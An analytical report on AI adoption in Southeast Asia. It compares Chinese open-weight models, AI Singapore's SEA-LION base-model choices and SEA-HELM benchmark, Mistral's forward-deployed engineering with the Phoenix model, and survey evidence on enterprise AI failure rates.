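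Other customers want the largest model they can get. Tze Jin Shee, a machine-learning specialist at Entermind AI, a Malaysian consultancy, told The Wire China in 2026 that Western developers had nothing open to offer at that size. DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, while Google's Gemma 4 has 31 billion. That complaint is weaker now that Mistral has released its trillion-parameter Large 4, which came out in October. The Chinese lead among large models is also less consistent than the totals show. Lambert and Brand compared models with others of similar size and age, and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did exceptionally well, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 were below the norm.

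A model needs to work well in local languages to be useful in the region. Chan points out that a cheap model that works well in English but badly in Khmer or Burmese is of little use to a clinic, and Microsoft credits better Asian-language ability for part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia. Alibaba lists 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3, its 2025 generation, including the main languages of Southeast Asia, though the list doesn't show how well the model handles each one. Developers can still use it as a starting point, as AI Singapore did with Qwen for its latest SEA-LION model.

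Qwen's popularity also attracts more users. As more developers build on it, the next developer finds more tools, guides and adapted versions, and Alibaba learns from what developers make. Luong (2026) describes this as a feedback loop between adoption and improvement in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission. OCBC's representative said the bank prefers models that many developers already know. Alibaba encourages adoption by offering free training and free tokens to Indonesian university staff and researchers.

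Chinese models may be losing one of these attractions, their free availability. The Wire China reported that Alibaba had closed its latest Qwen models and that MiniMax had changed its licence to take a share of the proceeds from especially profitable uses. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still publishing their weights freely. Companies that already use a Qwen model may have to switch to another developer if they want a newer open model.

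### Buying tokens from Chinese data centres

A company that lacks the hardware to run a large Chinese model can use one through a hosting provider, which may be in Singapore or Europe. Chinese companies now also offer to run the models in China and sell the output abroad.

Southeast Asia is a promising market for China's "token factories" because it is short of computing capacity. Indonesia had about 185 data centres with 274 megawatts of power in late 2025, against a government target of more than 2,000 megawatts by 2029, and the industry association estimates that only about 30% of the capacity is ready for AI. Singapore has so little room that operators have expanded across the border. In Vietnam, American export controls have lengthened the wait for advanced chips from eight weeks to 26. These figures come from Associated Press of Pakistan's *China's 'token factories' offer Southeast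 Asia faster path to AI adoption*, which draws heavily on China Economic Net, a Chinese state-run news site with an obvious interest in promoting the factories.

Governments and companies can respond by building local data centres. FPT in Vietnam, Indosat in Indonesia, YTL in Malaysia and Singtel's RE:AI have set out to provide AI computing that keeps data in the country. Each facility costs hundreds of millions of dollars, takes a year or more to build and needs chips that the US government can restrict. A company that buys tokens from abroad avoids all three problems and can start by spending little.

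In July 2026 Runjian, a company in the southern Chinese region of Guangxi, launched what it calls a token factory. It runs AI models itself and charges for the tokens, or units of text, they produce, whereas an ordinary data centre rents out machines by the hour. Its site in Nanning, a few hundred kilometres from Hanoi, connects to Southeast Asia over a dedicated cross-border line. Guangxi also has plenty of hydropower, which helps because electricity can make up 40% to 60% of a data centre's operating costs. At the launch, Runjian signed agreements with Indonesian and Malaysian partners, including the head of a research centre at Indonesia's national research agency and a Malaysian aerospace and defence company. The agreements show interest, but there is no figure yet for how many tokens customers in either country have bought.

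Other Chinese developers do earn much of their income abroad. MiniMax made 70% of its $79 million revenue in 2025 outside China, though that includes revenue from consumer apps as well as tokens. It also made an adjusted loss of $250 million that year, and buyers can't be sure that companies losing this much will keep their prices low.

### Reservations in the region

Runjian says that customers ask first where their data goes. It offers to install systems on the customer's own premises and is working on encryption that would let it process a request without being able to read it. Under the Chinese scheme for cross-border data, questions still reach a machine in China over the dedicated line, and only the results go back. Meanwhile, rules that require companies to keep data in the country are spreading in Southeast Asia. A bank can avoid this problem by downloading the same model's weights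 and running the model itself.

Downloading a model does not remove every concern. When The Wire China asked NurAI about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, NurAI's answers matched the Chinese government's justifications. Chan lists censorship, cybersecurity and political influence among the worries about Chinese platforms. But The Wire China found that people in Southeast Asia had fewer such qualms than Western critics, and some people there consider American AI just as bad.

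Governments also have a diplomatic worry. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, said that a formal agreement with Alibaba or Huawei would draw unwelcome attention from American authorities. Malaysia's 2026 budget names Google, Microsoft and Amazon as partners for AI infrastructure and training and mentions no Chinese company. Chan expects many governments in the region to use suppliers from both sides, as several of the companies already do.

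For many firms, getting results from any model is the harder problem. Lee (2026) reports in *Majority of firms in Southeast Asia that invested in AI struggle* that most companies in the McKinsey survey struggled to make measurable financial gains from AI, and that a shortage of skilled people was a key barrier. Cheap tokens don't fix that shortage. Andreas Bondan Satriadi, a deputy director at Indonesia's planning ministry, said at the Shanghai AI conference in July that partnerships with China should also train Indonesians to work with AI.

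## Why did Singapore build SEA-LION on Qwen?

AI Singapore built several versions of SEA-LION on Qwen mainly, it seems, because Qwen had become one of the best open-weight models for the region's languages. It has also used models from Meta, Google, Nvidia and a group of Swiss institutions, and it often changes or adds base models between versions.

### What SEA-LION is for

SEA-LION stands for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network. *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025), a speech by a Singaporean minister, dates the project to 2023. It is one of two national language models in a S$70 million government programme. Tan said SEA-LION was meant to give developers in Southeast Asia a model suited to the region that they could build on, not to compete with the world's most advanced models.

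Most large models are trained mainly on English, so they tend to do worse in languages such as Burmese and Tamil. They can also miss local customs or misunderstand speakers who mix English with a local language, as Singaporeans do in Singlish. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* describes how SEA-LION helped migrant workers from different countries with legal disputes in Thailand. According to Mark Pereira, who runs partnerships for the project, it could translate the workers' words and also take account of where they came from.

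The first version of SEA-LION came out in November 2023, Computer Weekly reports. AI Singapore trained it from scratch, in small sizes of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Every later version starts from another developer's model.

| Version | Released | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | November 2023 | None |
| v2 | 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) |
| v3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 (Google) |
| v3.5 | 2025 | Llama 3.1, by way of v3 |
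| v4 | August 2025 to early 2026 | Gemma 3, Qwen3 (Alibaba), Apertus (Swiss institutions) |
| v4.5 | May 2026 | Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 |
| v4.8 | September 2026 | Nemotron 3 (Nvidia) |
| v5 | November 2026 | Qwen, Nemotron, Gemma |

A model trained from scratch has to learn grammar, facts and reasoning from its training text, and there isn't much text in Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore has collected a little over a trillion tokens of it, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens across all languages. By starting from a finished model, AI Singapore gets the general abilities for free and can spend its money on training the model in Southeast Asian languages.

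Continued pre-training needs surprisingly little computing. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (Aulia, Dabeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took 114 hours for the smaller v4.8 model and 187 for the larger, on 32 Nvidia H200 chips. Even at an assumed $5 per chip per hour, both runs together would have cost less than $50,000. That excludes post-training, failed experiments, data and salaries, and salaries are probably the largest expense.

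### How AI Singapore made the first Qwen version

Most of the headlines about Singapore and Alibaba refer to Qwen-SEA-LION-v4. Alibaba announced the model on 24 November 2025, though AI Singapore's model card, the description published with the weights, already existed in October.

AI Singapore started with Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. It continued pre-training the model on about 100 billion tokens in Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. This is less than 0.3% of the text that Alibaba had used, but all of it was chosen for the region. AI Singapore then post-trained the model on about 8 million question-and-answer pairs. These figures are from its model card, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*.

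The programme's documents are inconsistent about the first of these steps. On GitHub, AI Singapore lists the Qwen version as fine-tuned only, with no continued pre-training. The model card is more likely to be right, because it is more detailed and Alibaba gives the same figure of 100 billion tokens.

According to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025), Alibaba supplied the base model and technical support for the post-training, while AI Singapore prepared the regional data, optimised the model and tested it. Alibaba therefore did more than publish the model, which matters for Mistral's claim that hands-on work sets it apart. But the announcement doesn't include how many engineers Alibaba provided or for how long, so the support could have ranged from a few calls to a joint team like the one Mistral formed with DSO.

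Alibaba also lists a new tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, among the improvements. Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* reports that the new one handles scripts such as Thai and Burmese better. Qwen models come with this type of tokeniser, so AI Singapore probably got it with Qwen and didn't have to develop it.

Both organisations stress that the model runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, which requires compression. At the usual two bytes each, the weights would take up 64 gigabytes. AI Singapore also publishes copies that store each weight in four bits, or half a byte. These weights take up about 16 gigabytes, which leaves room for the laptop's other software, but the compression makes the model somewhat less accurate.

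### Distillation and merging in version 4.5

On 20 May 2026 Montalan (2026), a member of the team, announced version 4.5, with one model built on Qwen3.6-27B and another on Google's small Gemma 4 E2B. For the Qwen model, AI Singapore dropped continued pre-training and used only distillation and merging.

In distillation, a large "teacher" model helps train a smaller "student" model. Suppose a text begins "Saya mau makan", Indonesian for "I want to eat". Ordinary training uses only the word that comes next in the text, perhaps "nasi" (rice), and treats every other word as wrong. A teacher produces a probability for every possible next token. It might give 50% to "nasi", 20% to "siang", which turns the phrase into "I want to have lunch", and almost nothing to "meja" (table). Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. This teaches the student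 which other words would have been acceptable, so it learns more from each sentence.

The teacher for v4.5 was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. The training text came from SEA-Instruct-2602, AI Singapore's own collection of regional examples. In distillation, the student model also picks up the teacher's mistakes, so if the large Qwen model writes poor Burmese, the small one will too.

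Merging combines the weights of two models that have the same structure. In the simplest form, each new weight is an average of the two old ones:

new weight = (1 − a) × original weight + a × retrained weight

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 keeps most of what the model learned from the regional data, and a value near 0 keeps the model close to the original. Teams use merging because training a model heavily on one kind of text can make it worse at other tasks, such as programming or mathematics.

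Distillation may also have drawn AI Singapore to Qwen. It is simplest when the teacher and student models divide text into the same tokens, because their probabilities can then be compared token by token. Alibaba has published both a very large model and a much smaller one that fits on a single chip, so AI Singapore could get teacher and student from one supplier.

According to AI Singapore's model card, Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT needs 51.1 gibibytes of chip memory, about what 27 billion parameters take up at two bytes each. On one H200 chip, it starts answering after 0.05 seconds and then produces about 70 tokens per second. On the older H100, it starts after 0.33 seconds and produces 49 tokens per second. A 1,000-token answer would take about 14 seconds on the H200 and 20 on the H100. AI Singapore measured these speeds with one request at a time, so they don't show how the model performs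 when a few hundred bank employees use it at once.

The card also warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety." AI Singapore tells developers to do their own safety training and says it hasn't tested how well the model resists prompts designed to trick it. Some of Alibaba's safety training for Qwen3.6 may survive, but further training can weaken it. Pereira told GovInsider that the makers of most global models do their safety training in English, so people can sometimes get a harmful answer by asking in another language. AI Singapore offers separate models, called SEA-Guard, that check prompts and answers for harmful content in a Southeast Asian context. A bank that downloads SEA-LION would have to add such a filter itself or pay someone to do it.

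### How SEA-HELM tests a model

AI Singapore measures its models with SEA-HELM, a set of tests it developed with a researcher at Stanford University, and publishes the results as an online ranking. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) describes five parts: standard language tasks such as translation and summarising; following instructions and holding a conversation; grammar; culture; and safety. The tests first covered Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and AI Singapore has since added Malay and Burmese.

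One Indonesian task gives the model a short paragraph about a village called Bodas. The village elders say its founder was Sundanese, which is why it has a Sundanese name, meaning "white". The question is "Dari mana asal kata Bodas?" ("Where does the word Bodas come from?"), and the expected answer is "bahasa Sunda" (Sundanese). The instructions, also in Indonesian, tell the model to put the word "Jawaban" ("answer") before its reply. A program compares the text after that label with the expected answer, so a model that gives the right answer without the label gets no credit.

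For its tests, the team prefers text that native speakers wrote in the language itself, because translations tend to contain stiff phrasing and foreign assumptions. When the team does translate a test, native speakers usually adapt the questions. For example, they removed instructions about capital letters because Thai, Tamil and Burmese have none. The instruction-following test penalises answers in the wrong language, so a model that follows 80% of the instructions but uses the right language only 90% of the time scores 72%.

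SEA-HELM then adjusts each result for guessing. On four-option questions, a model that picks at random gets about 25% right, so 25% becomes 0 and 100% stays at 100. A model that gets 70% right scores 60. SEA-HELM then averages the tasks within each skill, the skills within each language, and the languages.

Each language counts equally in that last average, however many people speak it, so one weak language can lower a model's score considerably, as happened to Qwen in early 2025. Qwen2.5-72B scored 69.8 in Indonesian, slightly better than Llama 3.1 70B, but only 44.9 in Tamil, where Llama scored 53.1 and the much smaller Gemma 2 27B scored 64.0. Tamil is an official language of Singapore. AI Singapore had good reason to prefer Llama and Gemma when it chose base models for v3 in 2024.

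SEA-HELM's main weakness as evidence is that AI Singapore both designs the tests and trains models for the same languages. It could unintentionally favour its own models, for example if its training examples resemble its test questions. But it applies the same tests to all models, and other developers' models often rank close to its own.

### How the Qwen version ranked

Alibaba announced in November 2025 that Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 was first on the SEA-HELM ranking among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. It was still first in spring 2026, when *gemma4 SEA*, an independent project, compared its own test results with the scores of 62 models on the ranking. The SEA-HELM scores that the project copied also show how much AI Singapore's training added to each base model's score.

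| Base model | Unmodified | SEA-LION version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 58.60 | 60.82 (v4) | 2.22 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.74 | 59.84 (v4) | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 51.58 | 52.18 (v4) | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.59 | 57.65 (v3) | 8.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.62 | 49.86 (v3) | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.97 | 43.47 (v3) | 10.50 |

The Qwen version beat the Gemma version by only one point and the Llama version by about three, although the Llama version had more than twice as many parameters. The Gemma version was first in Tamil and Filipino, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*.

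AI Singapore's training improved the older models a lot but the newer ones only a little. The team found a likely reason while working on Gemma 3. Google had probably already trained that model on the good public text in widely used languages such as Indonesian, so AI Singapore got better results from text the model hadn't seen. As Alibaba and Google train their own models on more Southeast Asian text, a regional team has less to add, at least in the most widely used languages.

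A company may not need SEA-LION, since Qwen3 Next, an unmodified Qwen model with 80 billion parameters, scored 60.73, about the same as Qwen-SEA-LION-v4. But Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 has fewer parameters, and its improvement in one language or in cultural knowledge could be larger than the average shows.

Qwen's position as the best base was also uncertain. The same project tested newer models on SEA-HELM's knowledge questions in six languages, excluding Tamil. Gemma 4 31B averaged 82.4 when it reasoned before answering, ahead of Qwen3.5 27B at 79.4. The two were nearly equal in Indonesian and Vietnamese, and Gemma's largest lead was in Burmese. Knowledge questions are only one part of SEA-HELM, so these scores don't show which model would be the better base for SEA-LION, but AI Singapore had reason to keep using both.

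### Did Singapore drop Meta for Alibaba?

Many reports present the Qwen version as a defection. In November 2025, TechNode wrote that Singapore's programme had moved SEA-LION from Meta's models to Qwen. In July 2026, the headline of *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) still included the phrase "SEA-LION swaps Llama for Qwen".

This is half true, in that Meta did lose its place. Llama was the base for v2 and one of two bases for v3, but AI Singapore's v4 collection and later releases contain no model built on it.

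The other half is misleading, because Alibaba didn't take that place alone. AI Singapore was already using Google's models a year earlier. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents the Llama and Gemma versions of v3 side by side. An earlier text of the same paper, *SEA-LION* (2025), reports training them on 200 billion tokens and 16.8 million instruction-answer pairs. The first v4 model, released in August 2025, was built on Gemma 3, and the Qwen version followed. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* collection on Hugging Face includes Gemma, Qwen and Apertus versions. When Ho's headline appeared, v4.5 had been out for two months with both a Qwen and a Gemma model.

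Test scores may explain why the Llama versions ended. In spring 2026, Meta's newer Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored 55.85 on SEA-HELM, while Gemma 3 scored 56.70 with only 12 billion. A team that wanted a model for laptops and single chips had little reason to choose Llama 4, regardless of its views on Meta or Alibaba.

### The reasons AI Singapore gives

The team has explained its choice of Gemma in more detail than its choice of Qwen. It wanted a base model that already handled many languages and could work with images as well as text. It judged 27 billion parameters large enough to learn complex patterns and small enough to train and run at reasonable cost. It also found that Gemma's tokeniser worked well on Southeast Asian text without changes. Google Cloud, like Alibaba, helped with the work. It provided the training system, and its engineers helped to make each training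 step almost twice as fast.

The model card cites Qwen's support for more than 100 languages and its advanced reasoning. Leslie Teo, who heads AI products at AI Singapore, said in Alibaba's announcement that the partnership would give the region AI that is "open, affordable, and locally relevant". These reasons also apply to Google's Gemma, so they explain why Qwen was good enough to use but not why anyone would choose it over Gemma.

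The better explanation is that the team wants to build on several base models. Early in 2026 Pereira listed four, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, and said the programme would expand its "multi-architectural strategy". Apertus comes from Swiss public research institutions that publish its training data, which neither Alibaba nor Google does for its models. AI Singapore trained its 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus on 6.4 million instruction examples, according to Featherless AI's *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026). Having several bases lets users choose by size, licence or country of origin. It also makes the programme less vulnerable if one developer stops publishing its models, as Alibaba has already done with some of its newest.

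The policy also has drawbacks, as v4.8 shows. In September 2026 AI Singapore released two models built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3, which was much weaker in some of the region's languages. The team used distillation again, this time with a 550-billion-parameter Nemotron model as the teacher. The student generated its own answers and the teacher assessed them token by token, so the training addressed mistakes the student had made.

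The larger v4.8 model rose from 49.30 to 63.44 on SEA-HELM. Its Tamil score rose from 21.83 to 56.35, and its Burmese score from 4.98 to 31.35, which is still poor. Aulia and colleagues attribute part of the remaining weakness to Nvidia's tokeniser, which they left unchanged. It splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokeniser did, so the same document uses about five times as much of the model's context window and costs about five times as much to send to a hosted service. More training can't fully fix this, so a team that picks a base model for other reasons may have to accept its tokeniser too.

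### No version built on Mistral

Mistral is not among the four foundations that Pereira listed, and AI Singapore didn't add it afterwards. *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*, a page on the model-release tracker LLM Reference, lists five v5 models from November 2026. Three, including the largest, have Qwen in their names, and the other two have Nemotron and Gemma. Ang's report that the latest SEA-LION uses Qwen is correct for most of the release.

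The programme doesn't mention Mistral in its published reasons for its choices. In early 2025, Susanto and colleagues did name Mistral and Anthropic's Claude as examples of major models that lacked support for most of the region's languages. But they cited a Mistral model from 2023 and counted more than 1,000 languages, most of which no large model supports, so their remark is weak evidence about Mistral's current models.

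AI Singapore supplied some of the language data for the model that Mistral and DSO built together, so Mistral's absence from SEA-LION does not mean that the two organisations avoid each other. AI Singapore may have found that Mistral's models offered no advantage over Gemma or Qwen at the sizes it wanted, or it may have had more help from the companies it chose.

AI Singapore could add a Mistral version fairly easily. It used examples from SEA-Instruct-2602 for both the Qwen version of v4.5 and the Nemotron models of v4.8, so it can reuse most of its regional data and tests with a new base model. Training must be repeated for each base model, but it takes days or weeks on a modest number of chips. Mistral would need to offer a model of a suitable size that handles the region's languages well, and AI Singapore could test that model with SEA-HELM.

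## How is Mistral's hands-on support meant to work?

AI Singapore can move SEA-LION to a new base model within weeks, and OCBC switches models whenever it finds one it likes better. So a developer can't count on its models alone to keep customers. Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, argues that customers need more than a model and that Mistral can supply the rest.

### The three components

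Janiewicz told Ang that delivering AI takes three components: the model itself, the technology to deploy it and turn it into workflows and applications, and forward-deployed engineering. When companies use Chinese models, she said, "one, or multiple, of those components are missing", and this usually keeps them from putting a system into regular use for real work.

The gap she has in mind is presumably in the software and the engineers, since anyone can download a good Chinese model and she doesn't claim that those models are worse. A customer can fill that gap itself, as OCBC did when it built its tools with its own staff. Mistral also sees a skewed sample of companies, because one that got a Qwen system working on its own has little reason to call Mistral.

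Mistral's own pages list a product for each component.

| Component | What Mistral sells |
|---|---|
| The model | Open-weight models such as Mistral Large 4, and Forge, for making custom versions |
| Technology underneath | A hosted service, reserved computing capacity, or software for the customer's own cloud or machines |
| Technology above | Studio, for building business systems, and Vibe, an assistant for research, coding and everyday tasks |
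| Engineering | Teams of engineers and scientists who work with the customer |

Mistral Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4*. Customers can use a model as it is or adapt it in Forge, Mistral AI writes in *#1 in Sovereign AI*.

Mistral AI's *Services* lists four ways for customers to run the result. They can use Mistral's hosted service, reserve capacity on its machines, install its software in their own cloud, or run everything on their own premises. The hosted service doesn't yet run in Southeast Asia, so customers who want it to run there have to wait for the planned service on Singtel's machines.

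Studio is the part most employees would notice. Mistral AI's *Build Enterprise Agents, Workflows & Apps in Mistral Studio* divides the work among agents, workflows and apps. In a bank, an agent might gather the documents for a loan application and look for inconsistencies. A workflow would send the file to a compliance officer and wait for approval, and the officer would read it in an app. Studio also records what the agent did, so the bank can trace a mistake.

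Mistral lists seven companies that already use Studio in production. Four of them, Accenture, Alten, Capgemini and Tata Consultancy Services, are service firms that build systems for other companies. Alten, however, says on the same page that it will build agents for clients and is still training its developers. The bank BNP Paribas and the shipping group CMA CGM are better evidence of production use, since both describe systems that they run.

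### Engineers who work with the customer

In forward deployment, a software company's engineers work directly with customers. At most software companies, engineers build one product for everyone, and salespeople or consultants deal with customers. Palantir, an American data-analysis company founded in 2003, made the practice well known. Its early customers included intelligence agencies, which couldn't send their data out and found it hard to describe their needs to outsiders. Palantir's engineers worked beside the agencies' analysts, built what the analysts needed, and added the useful parts to the company's main product.

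That last step separates forward deployment from ordinary consulting. If an engineer's work for one bank becomes a feature that the next bank can use, later projects cost less.

Geoff Soon, who runs Mistral's sales in Asia-Pacific, told Young that engineers at other technology firms typically only fine-tune models, while the people Mistral recruits help develop them. He also told Ang that almost all of Mistral's recent hires in Singapore were in science and engineering. If the scientists who make the models there do work closely with the engineers who build the agents, a problem an engineer finds at a customer's office can lead to a change in the model itself.

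### From the first meeting to the handover

Mistral sends four kinds of staff to a customer. Deployment strategists run the project, applied AI engineers build the applications, applied AI scientists work on the hardest modelling problems, and deployment engineers keep the system secure and running. Mistral's pages describe this work in general terms, so for a concrete example we return to the Indonesian bank that wants a system to answer branch employees' questions.

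Mistral and the bank's specialists begin by choosing a task where AI could bring a measurable benefit and agreeing on how to measure it. They might require the system to halve the number of calls from branches to head office, for example. It is important to set that target early. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a paper on measuring the value of company AI, criticises internal teams for choosing their thresholds after seeing the results.

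Next, the team checks whether the data is ready. The bank may have three versions of the same manual, two of them out of date, and someone who knows the bank has to decide which one to use. The engineers then use Studio's connectors to link the model to the right documents and systems. They need to follow the bank's access rules so that a cashier can't read personnel files.

The team decides only then whether to change the model. Mistral's phrase "training where it matters" implies that many projects need no training. For the branch system, a search tool and clear instructions may be enough. If they aren't, the scientists choose a base model and train it on the bank's material. Mistral AI's *AI transformation* says customers run the tailored model themselves.

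The team then tests the system against the target and against answers written by the bank's specialists. A trial in a few branches would probably turn up questions that nobody at head office had thought of. After that, the engineers connect the system to the bank's other software and set up monitoring, because rule changes can make accurate answers wrong within a few months.

The last step is the handover. Mistral AI's listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace for its Embedded AI Lab service includes "knowledge transfer" so that the customer's own team can run and expand the system. How thoroughly Mistral does this determines how much help the customer has to buy the following year.

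### Phoenix, the home affairs ministry's model

The best-documented project is Phoenix, a family of models that Mistral made with HTX, the home affairs ministry's technology agency. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes the newest, which has 123 billion parameters and reads images as well as text. HTX unveiled the model in late April 2026, at the trade show where it signed its master agreement with Mistral. The report followed in May, which probably explains why some sources date the model to that month.

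HTX wanted its own model for two reasons. First, its officers need answers about Singapore's laws, policies and agency jargon. HTX wanted the model to hold this knowledge in its weights because it planned to run it on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. Second, it wanted its staff to learn how to train large models. They had already made a smaller one, Phoenix 1.0 Small, from a smaller Mistral base.

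HTX based the new model on Mistral Medium 3.1. Mistral hadn't published Medium 3.1's weights, so HTX couldn't have downloaded them and done the work alone. The training had five stages.

| Stage | Tokens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 1 trillion | Regional languages and knowledge of Singapore |
| Long-context training | 250 billion | Inputs of up to about 131,000 tokens |
| Instruction training | About 16 billion | Answering questions and following instructions |
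| Singapore training | About 22 billion | Local law, policy and scenes |
| Preference training | 5 billion | Better style and fewer answers that never end |

The first stage alone used ten times as much text as AI Singapore used in continued pre-training for its first Qwen version. Text in 12 languages, including Malay, Indonesian, Tamil and Chinese, made up 53% of the mix. The team repeated important sources such as Singapore's legislation up to four times and cut back on general web pages. It also included some of the original training data to keep the model from losing what it had learned.

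HTX's local knowledge mattered most in the fourth stage. Automatic captioning software might label a photograph "Playground", and HTX's annotators would change the label to "Toa Payoh Dragon Playground", a well-known landmark in a public housing estate. They would correct "Fire Engine" to "Electric Pump Ladder". For the legal material, large models wrote questions and answers based on official documents, and a filter removed answers that strayed from the source.

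Mistral supplied the base model, eight of the 27 core contributors, and a larger model, Mistral Large 3, as the teacher for distillation. The other 19 contributors worked for HTX, which also funded the project. Continued pre-training ran on an on-premises cluster of Nvidia GB200 chips. The list of contributors doesn't show where Mistral's eight were based, so it can't confirm Soon's claim that scientists in Singapore develop the models.

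The computing needed to train a 123-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would cost roughly $1 million. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, or about 7 × 10²³ in total. If each chip managed 10¹⁵ a second, that would take around 200,000 chip-hours, at an assumed $5 an hour. The estimate is over 20 times the similar one for SEA-LION v4.8, and it leaves out the later stages and salaries.

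HTX and Mistral compared Phoenix with several open-weight models, including a Qwen 3.5 model of almost the same size. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore law | 86.4 | 61.4 |
| Singapore government policy | 92.7 | 80.1 |
| Singapore scenes and landmarks | 75.1 | 64.3 |
| Public safety terms (HT-Lexicon) | 90.8 | 86.9 |
| Reading in Malay | 92.7 | 91.5 |
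| Reading in Tamil | 84.5 | 82.8 |
| Document images (DocVQA) | 93.1 | 95.9 |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 86.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 50.0 | 95.6 |
| Programming (LiveCode) | 32.4 | 42.8 |

Phoenix was well ahead on Singapore's law and policy, and slightly ahead in Malay and Tamil. Qwen was slightly ahead in English and Chinese and won all 12 tests of general ability, some by a wide margin. An officer would do better with Phoenix for questions about the penal code, but probably better with Qwen for writing a program to sort case files.

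The customisation seems to have done little harm to the model's general abilities. After instruction training, Phoenix scored 86.4 on a test of general knowledge, against 86.0 for the unmodified Mistral model. Its score for translating English into Tamil rose from 27.7 to 36.8 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to human translations. But its score on mathematics with images fell from 73.8 to 66.1. Much of Phoenix's general weakness against Qwen therefore probably came from the base model HTX started with.

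HTX designed the tests behind its results on Singapore topics, and Lim reports that it developed HT-Lexicon jointly with Mistral. The team removed training text that overlapped with the tests, which makes simple memorisation less likely. The larger problem is that every model had to answer from memory. An air-gapped network can still hold a searchable copy of the statutes, but HTX and Mistral didn't test how well Qwen would do with one.

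They did test how closely models could reproduce the wording of statutes from memory. Phoenix scored 0.619 on a scale where 1 means the answer contains exactly the same words as the statute, in any order. That was much better than comparable open models, but not accurate enough to rely on for quoting the law. HTX would still want a search tool for that, and a good one might reduce Phoenix's lead.

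Phoenix also takes a lot of computing power to run for its size. It uses all 123 billion parameters for each token, while the Qwen model uses 10 billion of its 122 billion. HTX found that a group of four Nvidia B200 chips could serve 64 people at once, each at about 45 tokens a second, and it planned to add groups as demand grew.

In 2025 HTX said it would introduce Phoenix gradually, as a chatbot for officers and as a service that developers could build into other software. On Mistral's home page, HTX's chief AI officer says the partnership has "greatly enhanced the productivity of public safety officers". HTX's announcements don't give figures for how many officers use Phoenix or how much time they save. The project is good evidence that Mistral can help a capable customer build a specialised model, but much weaker evidence for Janiewicz's main point, which is about getting systems into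 daily use.

### Does outside help get more projects into use?

Mistral says on its AI transformation page that 95% of AI initiatives "stall or fail to deliver value" because they can't deal with an organisation's particular complexities. It doesn't name a source there, but the figure matches one in *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

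Between January and June 2025, they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They called the findings preliminary. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a paper on why company AI projects stall, gives larger numbers for the same research: 150 interviews and about 350 survey responses. The original report is the better source for its own sample.

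The 95% are pilots that had no measurable effect on profit and loss, while the other 5% were "extracting millions in value", according to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025). That is a demanding standard, because the branch system in the Indonesian bank could save every cashier ten minutes a day without visibly affecting the accounts. The researchers also didn't show that organisational complexity caused the failures, although Mistral's wording suggests it did.

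Other surveys are less bleak but still show a problem. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, which *EnterpriseVal* cites, 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of the business and 39% credited it with some effect on earnings. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) cites an S&P Global finding that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% to 42% in one year. All these surveys are from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a lot since.

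The finding that helps Mistral most is that projects with outside suppliers or partners succeeded about 67% of the time in the NANDA research, more often than internal projects. Fortune (2025) wrote that internal projects succeeded "only one-third as often", which would be about 22%. Serokell's *Beyond the Hype* gives around 33%, or half as often. Serokell's figure is more likely to be right, since a reporter could easily turn "one-third" into "one-third as often".

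Even a twofold difference doesn't show that the outside help was the cause. Companies may buy help for standard tasks, where good products already exist, and give the unusual and difficult ones to their own staff. The outside group also includes companies that bought a finished tool, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of engineers who work with the customer. The sample may also be too small for a precise estimate. If the figures came from one project at each of the 52 organisations, and half of those projects were internal, the difference of 33 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 26 points either way.

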